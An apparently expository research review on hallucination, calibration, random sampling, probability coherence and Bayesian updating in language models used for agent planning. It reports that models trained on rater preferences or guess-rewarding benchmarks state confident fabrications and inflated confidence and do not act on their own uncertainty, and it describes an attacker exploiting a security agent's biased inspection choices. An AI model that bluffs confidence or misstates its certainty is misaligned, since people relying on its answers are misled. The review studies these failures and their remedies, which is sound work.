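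*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate responses often prefer confident ones, so a model trained on their ratings can get a higher reward for making up an answer than for saying it doesn't know. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters during training, tend to score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct.

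### The argument that tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues try to explain why language models produce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. The first part of their argument concerns the base model. They divide plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contains no errors. They then turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They test the classifier on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors, and prove that

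error rate of the language model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it accepts and those texts' true share of the data. It is a weak measure of calibration. If δ is large, rescaling those probabilities would lower the training loss, so training should make δ small.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the classifier can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Its error rate is therefore high, and the formula implies that a well-calibrated base model that names a date will usually be wrong. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the share that appears exactly once in the training data indicates how often the model will err. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get roughly 20% or more wrong.

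The exact bound is looser because it subtracts 2/364, δ and a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for one million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

The same reasoning applies to a simulated terminal. Facts about one company's server may appear once or never in the training data, and they don't follow from general patterns. A model that has to produce output will then invent something plausible.

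The second part of the argument is that tests often reward guessing. Suppose two models each know 60% of the answers. One guesses on the rest, gets 10% of those right and scores 64%, while the other says "I don't know" and scores 60%. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, the guesser would average −2.6 points per question and the other model 0.6. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers choose models and training methods by such scores, and so favour models that guess.

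They propose stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. At t = 90%, the penalty is 9 points, the same stakes as in the first section's decision example.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a stated threshold for answering. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one.

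The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, which lowered ordinary accuracy. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

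### Objections to the argument

Some critics think training and tests don't fully explain the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* presents the argument alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true, because a model that says "I don't know" fails to give the correct answer without stating a falsehood. This difference matters for a planner, which can check the environment when the model abstains.

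The blogger russabbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that the argument confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. The training objective does reward likely text, whether or not it is valid, but the theorem doesn't assume otherwise. It shows that a model can fit error-free text well and still produce errors.

A stronger objection is that the evidence linking benchmarks to overconfidence is indirect. The 2026 experiment shows that the scoring rule affects which method looks better. It doesn't compare models developed under different scoring rules, so it can't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. Human raters' preference for confident answers could produce much of it.

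Kalai and colleagues use "calibration" in an unusual sense, to mean that a model's probabilities over whole texts match the training data. They conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such a model can still be well calibrated in the sense a planner needs, where events it forecasts at 80% happen 80% of the time.

### Training and correcting for calibration

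A reward can include confidence as well as correctness. The planning model by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section earned 1 for success, minus the Brier score of its forecast. Suppose an answer is right with probability q and the model states confidence c. Its expected reward is

q − [q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²]

The average reward is highest when c = q, where it equals q². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. In the example above, it earns an average of 0.36 by choosing A with 60% confidence, and 0.16 by choosing B with 40%. So in principle, the model can maximize this reward without trading accuracy for calibration.

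Yaldiz and colleagues change the training of the final token instead. They train the model to give the answer a probability of 100% when it is right, and towards equal probabilities for all the options when it is wrong. They still train the reasoning with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy and then calibration error, both in percent, for the four-billion-parameter model.

| | Original model | Trained on correct answers only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with calibration |
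|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.4 / 10.7 | 89.8 / 4.8 | 92.8 / 6.7 | 93.7 / 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 89.6 / 7.1 |
| XSTest | 80.9 / 18.2 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 87.6 / 8.9 |

Across three model sizes and four tests, the new method's calibration error was 3 to 8 points lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve cases and fell in four, by at most 2.7 points. Training on the correct answers alone, without reasoning, usually gave better calibration but lower accuracy. Unlike in most post-training, a model trained this way learns to predict a single decision token, as an ordinary classifier would.

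The targets in the new method are slightly overconfident. If an answer is right with probability q and there are C options, the training loss is lowest at a confidence of q + (1 − q)/C. For a yes-or-no decision that is right 70% of the time, that confidence is 85%. A planner that needs the probability of success would do better with a target that makes the loss lowest at q.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first figure should match the model's chance of solving the problem, which researchers can estimate from several attempts, and the second should match the chance that this particular answer is correct. If the model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before reasoning should be about 60%, and its confidence afterwards should be higher for correct attempts than for incorrect ones. The method improves calibration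 on maths and factual questions without a substantial loss of accuracy.

Temperature scaling can also correct a model's probabilities after training. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. For example, if a model assigns 95% and 5% to two options, a temperature of 2 changes these to 81% and 19%. Researchers usually choose T using questions with known answers. *SupportCal* chooses it by comparing the post-trained model with its base model, so it doesn't need the answers.

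Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, maps each confidence level to the accuracy observed near it, without reversing the order of any two forecasts. *BAS* (2026) applies it to five models on factual questions and reports that calibration error typically fell from 60–90% to a few percent. Such a correction can't make a model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it works only if new questions resemble those used to fit it.

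### Confidence in predicted outcomes

The system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* calculates its confidence in a prediction as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all its tokens. This score can be high even when the model is uncertain about the most important part of the prediction. Suppose the model is certain of 49 of the 50 tokens in a prediction but gives a probability of 50% to the other, which determines whether the action works. The whole prediction has a probability of 50%, but its confidence score is 98.6%.

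The paper compares these scores with F1, the measure of word overlap from the section on next-state prediction.

| | Average confidence | Average F1 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.1% | 76.5% | 66.3% |
| SciWorld | 97.7% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

The last column shows how often the more confident of two predictions was also the more accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so the confidence scores contain some information about which predictions to trust. The scores are far too high to use as probabilities, but the gap between them and F1 is only a rough measure of overconfidence because F1 isn't a probability.

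The cut-offs for discarding weak predictions are correspondingly high, such as 99.999%. In all eight settings, agents that saw only the predictions above the cut-off succeeded 1 to 7 points more often than agents that saw all of them. But in two of its four settings, GPT-5.4-mini did better with no world model than with the filtered predictions.

MLE-World, a model that Ko and colleagues built to predict the output of machine-learning programs, begins each prediction with a token for whether the program will run cleanly or fail with one of 81 types of error. The probability of that token is the confidence score. Because the token comes before any reasoning or predicted output, it can't merely repeat an earlier conclusion. The researchers sorted 1,700 new programs into five groups by confidence. As confidence rose, the predicted error type, printed output and validation score matched the real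 runs more often. The scores therefore rank predictions usefully, but this result doesn't show that they are calibrated.

An agent can use the scores to run a program only if confidence is below a threshold, and otherwise rely on the prediction. The threshold is 50% for predicted successes, which take a long time to run, and 56% or 83% for predicted failures, which usually crash within seconds. This saved 30% to 40% of the real running time in five search methods, with little clear effect on the quality of the results. In a separate test with one of the methods, choosing which programs to skip by confidence took 19% less running time than choosing at random, for a similar result.

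The agent also runs any program with a new best predicted score, however confident it is in the prediction. This is a sensible protection against the optimizer's curse, and it works because a failed training run only wastes time. It wouldn't work for an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's records, because the agent would have to take the action to check the prediction.

### From single steps to whole tasks

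A planner may need the chance that a whole task succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster can be calibrated on every step and still be wrong about the whole run. Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time. A forecast of 90% for each step is then calibrated, but the chance that both succeed depends on how their failures are related. It is 81% if the failures are independent, 90% if the steps always fail together, and 80% if they never do.

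In general, the chance that both steps succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With more steps, the possible range becomes very wide. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time could all succeed anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, and independence gives 35%. Lin and colleagues find that errors are related across the steps of real agent runs, so multiplying the step probabilities isn't reliable.

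The product would be correct if each probability assumed that all the earlier steps had succeeded. In practice, an agent often has no confirmation that they did. If it treats a file as saved when it wasn't, the probability it assigns to every later step that uses the file will be too high.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents could predict their own success, using four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number can be informative because a run that is still going after 40 steps has often got into difficulty. Stated confidence that doesn't improve on this baseline gives the planner little information about the particular task.

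A forecast at the end of a run comes too late to prevent a harmful action, so the researchers measured calibration at several checkpoints during each run. They found that averaging over checkpoints could hide overconfidence late in a run. Suppose an agent always gives itself a 70% chance of success. If three quarters of its forecasts come early, when 80% of runs go on to succeed, and the rest come late, when only 40% do, the overall success rate is 70% and the agent looks perfectly calibrated, even though its late forecasts are 30 percentage points too high.

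## Tests of sampling and belief updating

A planner can run many rollouts of a world model and average the results without needing explicit probabilities. This works only if the model produces each outcome about as often as the real environment would.

Suppose an action gains 5 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so the agent should not take it. If the simulator draws the failure only 1% of the time, the planner values the action at 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = +3.95 and takes it. More rollouts only narrow the estimate around this wrong value, with a standard error of 0.33 after a thousand. The action looks worth taking whenever the simulator draws the failure less than 4.8% of the time.

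This can happen even if the network assigns the right probabilities to its tokens. Software that runs language models often uses a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If one token decides between success and failure, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 10% chance of failure into 1.2%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes a model that gives heads a probability of 51% and tails 49%. At a temperature of 0, that model would choose heads every time.

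### Asking a model for random numbers

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can draw from a distribution named in the prompt. Each call asked for one value: a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, or a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researchers then compared the collected answers with the requested distribution.

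The models' reasoning showed that they understood the distributions, but two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.0 Pro each failed all three tests. Even in the best case, a sampler that followed the distribution would be that far off in fewer than one in 10⁴¹ attempts. The models favoured particular numbers, such as 7 and 42. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time the researchers asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

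The order of the options also affected the answers. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", a model tended to choose "up". When "up" and "down" came first, it tended to choose "left" and "right". Even at very high temperatures, the answers failed the tests, and many no longer followed the required format.

Post-training seems to be part of the cause. With reasoning turned off, the researchers read the probability that each model assigned to each digit, which should be 10%. Qwen3-8B assigned 66% to its most likely digit, and the post-trained version of OLMo 3 assigned 69%. In the base versions of both models, every digit got between about 5% and 14%. As the previous section explained, rewarding correct answers pushes a model towards always giving the likeliest one. That tendency may carry over to questions where no answer is better than another.

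### Four servers and an attacker

The bias matters in practice when someone can exploit it. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request. They explained in the prompt that an attacker would adapt to the agent's behaviour, and instructed the agent to choose each server with equal probability. An attacker who knows the agent's habits will attack the server it inspects least. If the agent follows its instructions, this attacker succeeds 75% of the time, and no other policy would lower that rate.

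Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B 30%. It almost never inspected A or D, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time. The same attack would succeed 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

Other model families have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, without reasoning first, and repeated each of 200 questions 50 times. Scores ranged from 0, for always making the same choice, to 1, for choosing evenly. On English questions with pictures, Grok 4 Fast scored 0.68, GPT-5.1 scored 0.27 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.07.

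A simulator usually has to draw outcomes with unequal probabilities. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple case of this by asking four models to return a 1 with a stated probability, from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. Llama 3.1 70B's frequency of 1s differed from the stated probability by about 20 percentage points on average. The model was good, however, at judging whether a sequence produced by ordinary software matched a stated probability. Stating the chances of both outcomes, instead of only one, halved Llama's error, but the best wording varied by model. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

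Simulating a website or a server is harder than any of these tasks because the prompt doesn't state the probabilities. The model has to estimate how often an action fails and also sample failures at that rate.

### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to supply the randomness from outside. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to convert it into a sample. To choose among seven colours, for example, a model multiplied 0.639 by 7 and took the fifth colour because the result was between 4 and 5. Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters passed the test for digits this way, and those with at least eight billion also passed the test for the bell curve. In the earlier example, the simulator would write out a failure whenever the number was below 0.1. The system has to supply a new number for every draw, and the model has to reason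 through each conversion, which takes a lot of computation in a search with thousands of rollouts.

A model can also run a random number generator in code. The Gemini models wrote suitable Python code, but separate calls tended to return the same few values, probably because the environment that ran the code had fixed the seed, the starting number from which a generator computes its whole output. Results improved when the prompt told the models to set the seed from the current time, which Gemini 3.0 Pro did reliably and Gemini 2.5 didn't. Calls made at almost the same moment could still give biased results. Gu and colleagues suggest a shared sampler that keeps its state between calls.

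Xiao and colleagues propose verbalised rejection sampling, in which software flips a fair coin and the language model decides whether to keep the result. If heads stands for success and tails for failure, the model should keep every success and one failure in nine to get a 10% failure rate. On average, 18 flips would then yield nine successes and one failure, so each usable draw takes 1.8 flips and as many calls to the model.

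This method cut Llama's average error from about 20 points to 6. A perfect sampler would still show an error of about 3 points with 100 draws at each probability. But the model has to make the one-in-nine choice itself. If it kept only 2% of the failures, the final failure rate would be about 2%, and the planner would again take the bad action.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, have the model generate a random number without outside randomness. The model writes two strings of 16 characters, shuffles each and compares them position by position. It writes a 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code, and a 0 otherwise. The 16 binary digits give a number between 0 and 1. If the model overuses "K" or "7", it does so in both strings, so the preference largely cancels out.

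Ties always count as 0, which leaves a small bias. If 4% of positions tie and the positions are otherwise independent, a 10% failure would occur about 11.5% of the time, which is accurate enough for the decision above.

The method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, measured by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the draws and the target. For numbers between 0 and 1, it reduced this gap from 0.72 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.27 to 0.08 for Qwen3.5-27B. With 200 draws, a perfect sampler would stay below about 0.10 in 95% of trials, so Claude's draws were still noticeably biased. Each draw also requires a long written calculation, in which weaker models make mistakes. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for security because an adversary may be able to predict the strings, so it would be a poor choice for the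 server patrol.

### Do the stated probabilities fit together?

A planner can avoid sampling by asking the model for the probability of failure and doing the multiplication itself. The model's stated probabilities then need to be accurate and consistent with each other. If they are inconsistent, the planner's decision can depend on how it phrased the question.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked separately about each event, both together, either one, and one without the other. The answers should satisfy identities such as

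P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

On average, the models' probability judgments did not satisfy the identity. The total tended to be too high for identities that add more probabilities than they subtract, as this one does. Human judgments show the same pattern. The larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave as if they mixed each estimate with a prior belief centred on 50%. An underlying probability θ then becomes, on average,

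(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where N is the amount of evidence consulted and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, a 1% chance becomes 10.8%. If an action can fail in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, the separate answers would add up to 108%. Asked directly for the chance of any failure, the same model would say 18%, and the truth is 10%. Random noise in the judgments could explain the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't settle which account is right.

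Newer models do better on such tests. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions about the 2020 US presidential election that people had answered incoherently. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. It sometimes rated a combination of two events, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more likely than one of the events, but never as more likely than each of them.

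### Probabilities that depend on a hidden state

Planning under uncertainty relies on another identity, the law of total probability. In the first section's server example, this rule gave the update an 89.1% chance of success by averaging over the cases of a healthy and a faulty server. If a model gives the same figures for each part of that calculation but estimates the overall chance at 93%, an agent with a 90% threshold will run the update if it asks for the overall chance directly, but not if it calculates the chance from the parts.

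*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested this on seven current models. Each problem contained records from which the model could infer a hidden state, such as whether a news source was careful. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden state, and the probability of the event given each state. Potash then compared the direct answer for the event with the probability implied by the other answers.

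He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. At 90%, a gap of 0.35 is the distance to about 86% or 93%. Some questions came in three wordings, so he could estimate how much inconsistency remained after removing variation due to wording.

| | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
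| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The last column is a root mean square from a smaller set of questions, so a few large gaps can push it above the average. These estimates are imprecise, but the evidence for persistent inconsistency is clear for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, although GPT-6.1 Sol's inconsistency is very small. Averaging repeated answers would help GLM more than Gemini, because more of GLM's inconsistency comes from wording.

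The two most coherent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. All seven models did well on simple problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the event required several linked claims to be true, conditions closer to those an agent faces in practice. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

A planner can also use the gap between the two answers as a warning sign without knowing the right answer. In every model, errors were two to five times as large when the gap was large as when it was small. An agent could ask both ways and gather more information when the results disagree. Which answer it should trust would depend on the model, because when the gap was large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

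In the small part of the test that concerned interventions, the models' answers about the effect of an action were almost always consistent with their other answers. In one exception, DeepSeek put the effect of charging batteries slowly at 67%, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its other answers implied the correct figure, 61%.

### Learning a coin's bias

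An agent also has to revise its probabilities as it makes observations. Coin flips are a simple test because the right answer is known. If every bias is equally likely at first, then after k heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1) / (n + 2).

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of heads directly from the token probabilities of several small open models. Before seeing any flips, all the models gave heads a higher probability than tails. Telling the base models the coin's bias helped little, and they mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing the models example flips helped much more. Even three examples improved the predictions considerably, although a hundred didn't make them exact.

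The researchers then changed the coin's bias from 75% to 25% halfway through a sequence of 100 flips. The models adapted faster than the formula above, as though they gave less weight to older flips. A simple rule described this behavior well. It keeps one score for heads and another for tails, multiplies both by a discount γ after each flip, and adds 1 to the score of the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is the heads score divided by the total. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the post-trained version. Post-training also lowered γ for Gemma 2 but raised it for Mistral.

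Under this rule, a single tails after a long run of heads lowers the predicted chance of heads to γ. The post-trained Llama's prediction would fall from near certainty to 47%. If the coin never changes, the correct prediction after 50 heads and one tails is 96%. Discounting older evidence makes sense if a server's condition can change without warning, but otherwise a model like this would overreact to one failed request.

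Discounting also makes the order of the evidence matter. With γ at 0.88 and both scores starting at 1, five heads followed by five tails give a 36% chance that the next flip is heads, and the reverse order gives 64%. If the coin's bias is fixed, both orders should give 50%. The 2026 review *Everything Is Prediction* treats sensitivity to the order of examples as a direct violation of Bayesian inference.

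Other models react too strongly or too weakly whatever order the evidence comes in. *BayesBench* (2026) shows models up to 100 coin flips, one at a time, using coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Smaller models' predictions often stay too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions frequently move too far towards 0% or 100%. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the right prediction is a 74.5% chance of heads, so a model that predicted 95% would wrongly pass a 90% threshold.

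The wording of the question may explain some of this overconfidence. *BayesBench* prompts the model to predict the next flip and measures the probability it assigns to the answer "heads", so a model that always gives the likelier answer will look overconfident.

### Learning from imagined evidence

Rollouts raise a further problem because the model's own predictions become part of its prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates this with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. The generated results contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the model's predictions about the drug.

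Suppose 30 of the 50 patients are free of symptoms. The formula for coins gives the next patient a 31/52, or 59.6%, chance of being symptom-free. If the model generates a symptom-free patient, its next prediction rises to 32/53, and if it generates a patient with symptoms, the prediction falls to 31/53. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 31/52. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the average rose to 65% instead, the model's predictions would have become more optimistic because of data it generated itself, and a planner that used long rollouts would base its plans on estimates that were too optimistic.

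Falck and colleagues tested this property in models from 2023 and earlier. Most models passed when they were given 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. When the data came from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test about patients with symptoms and a disease.

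As Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 saw more flips, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than it should have. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. An agent that relied on such a model would have trouble judging whether another observation was worth making.

These failures show that the models weren't doing exact Bayesian inference. They are consistent with the experiments on small models, in which networks represented belief states accurately after training on a single process. A general-purpose model must instead infer from the prompt that the order of the flips doesn't matter, and each flip it generates is another chance for it to stop treating the order as irrelevant.

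### Training models to update

Updating can also fail because the model does not use new evidence. In *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 2's performance at inferring a user's preferences did not change as it received more information.

Suppose half of all travellers care mainly about price and choose the cheaper of two flights 80% of the time, while the rest choose it 30% of the time. After seeing a traveller choose the cheaper flight once, an assistant should be 73% sure that the traveller cares mainly about price. After a second such choice, it should be 88% sure. The probability it assigns to the traveller choosing the cheaper flight next time should rise from 55% at the start to 66% after the first choice and 74% after the second.

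In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a flight recommendation task to train language models to update their beliefs. The models learned to imitate the predictions of a program that performed the Bayesian calculation, as van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. Early in a conversation, the program's best guess may be wrong because it has too little information about the user. Imitating these guesses can therefore teach a model how much to conclude from limited evidence, which correct answers alone don't show.

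The researchers report that the training greatly improved the models' updating and that the skill carried over to new tasks. Building this kind of teacher requires listing the possible hidden states and specifying how likely each observation is in each state. That is practical for a traveller choosing between flights, but a company's software has far too many possible states, so an agent working there would have to rely on what its model had learned from simpler problems.

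## Experiments on decisions under uncertainty

An agent can choose badly because its belief is wrong, because it misuses a correct belief, or because it gathers too little information. It could make any of these mistakes with the server update from the first section, which was worth running only if its chance of success was above 90%. After one answered test request, that chance was 89.1%. An agent that put it at 95% would have a wrong belief, and one that put it at 89.1% but ran the update anyway would be misusing a correct belief. An agent that gave up on the update without sending another request would be gathering too little information. The server would answer that request 82.5% of the time, and the update would then be worth 0.54, so the request is worth about 0.45 on average, minus any loss from sending it.

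A success rate alone doesn't show which fault caused an agent's failures, and different faults need different fixes. For instance, better calibration won't help an agent that ignores its own confidence estimates.

### Confidence that doesn't change the decision

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the confidence they state. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K (school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. In the prompt, they told the models the penalty, which went up to 100, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer.

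This scoring matches the Kalai and colleagues proposal described in the section on calibration, so the optimal rule is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold is 90% for a penalty of 9 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence barely changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. The table shows results for five of them on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Utility is the average score divided by 1 + λ, which makes different penalties comparable. At penalties this high, it is roughly the negative of the share of questions the model answered wrongly.

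| | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Utility of the model's own decisions | Utility with the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

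The last column shows each model's utility when an answer counts only if the model's stated confidence reaches the threshold. This rule raised the utility of all ten models by between 0.31 and 0.69, and removed more than half of the loss for nine of them. All ten still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. The remaining loss comes from stated confidence that was far too high.

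Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty accurately but don't act on those estimates. This conclusion fits the results on GPQA Diamond better than those on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash's calibration error was only 0.06, and the rule still improved every model's utility, by 0.02 to 0.16 averaged over all penalties.

Judging a model's decisions only against its stated confidence can be misleading. Of the ten models, Qwen3-Next made the smallest errors by that measure on Humanity's Last Exam, because its stated confidence was close to 100% and it answered accordingly, but its actual losses were among the larger ones.

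The prompt may have discouraged abstention, since it asked models to "provide your best answer" while also allowing them to abstain. However, a second version that told them to abstain if they were not confident enough changed almost nothing. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models declined more often as the threshold rose, though not often enough. That experiment used more capable models and told them the threshold, whereas the models here had to work it out from the penalty. An agent's designers can avoid the problem by having ordinary code apply the threshold, but the result will still depend on the confidence figures.

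### Trying the less promising option

Researchers often study information gathering with bandit problems, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among several buttons, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. To earn the most, it must sometimes choose buttons that don't look best so far.

Suppose one of five buttons gives a reward 60% of the time and each of the others does so 40% of the time. A greedy agent presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average reward. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and at least one other does, the agent never returns to it, because its average stays at zero while another button's stays above zero. This happens with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 35%.

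In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 soon stopped pressing the best button. Some other combinations of model and prompt had the opposite fault and pressed all the buttons about equally often.

Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and listed how often it had pressed each button and each button's average payout. It failed when the same prompt left out that summary. The summary does some of the belief tracking for the model, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that it may be hard to write one for a more complex environment.

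Greedy behaviour persisted in somewhat newer models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters over 50 rounds. With ten buttons, even the better models tried only 65% of them on average, and with twenty, at most 45%. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten rounds. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the choices that followed correct reasoning were greedy, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more, though still not enough.

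The names of the options can matter too. *Semantic Bandits*, a 2026 paper, finds that a model's prior associations bias which options it explores.

A score on a bandit task reflects both how well a player gathers information and how well the player uses it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that separates the two. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Only that final answer counts. If the first button pressed in a game shows red, the chance that it is the biased one rises from 25% to 37.5%. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be biased, and it wins 67.8% of games on average.

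The researchers calculated how often the best possible final answer would have been right, given the evidence each player had collected. If this figure is below 67.8%, the player gathered poor evidence. If the player's actual success rate is lower still, the player also used that evidence poorly. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor evidence by 3.0. Several models matched or beat human players at using evidence, but none gathered it as well as the humans. The models' weaker evidence gathering doesn't seem to come from a lack of reasoning, because one model wrote more when choosing what to press than when giving its final answer.

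### Posterior sampling in separate steps

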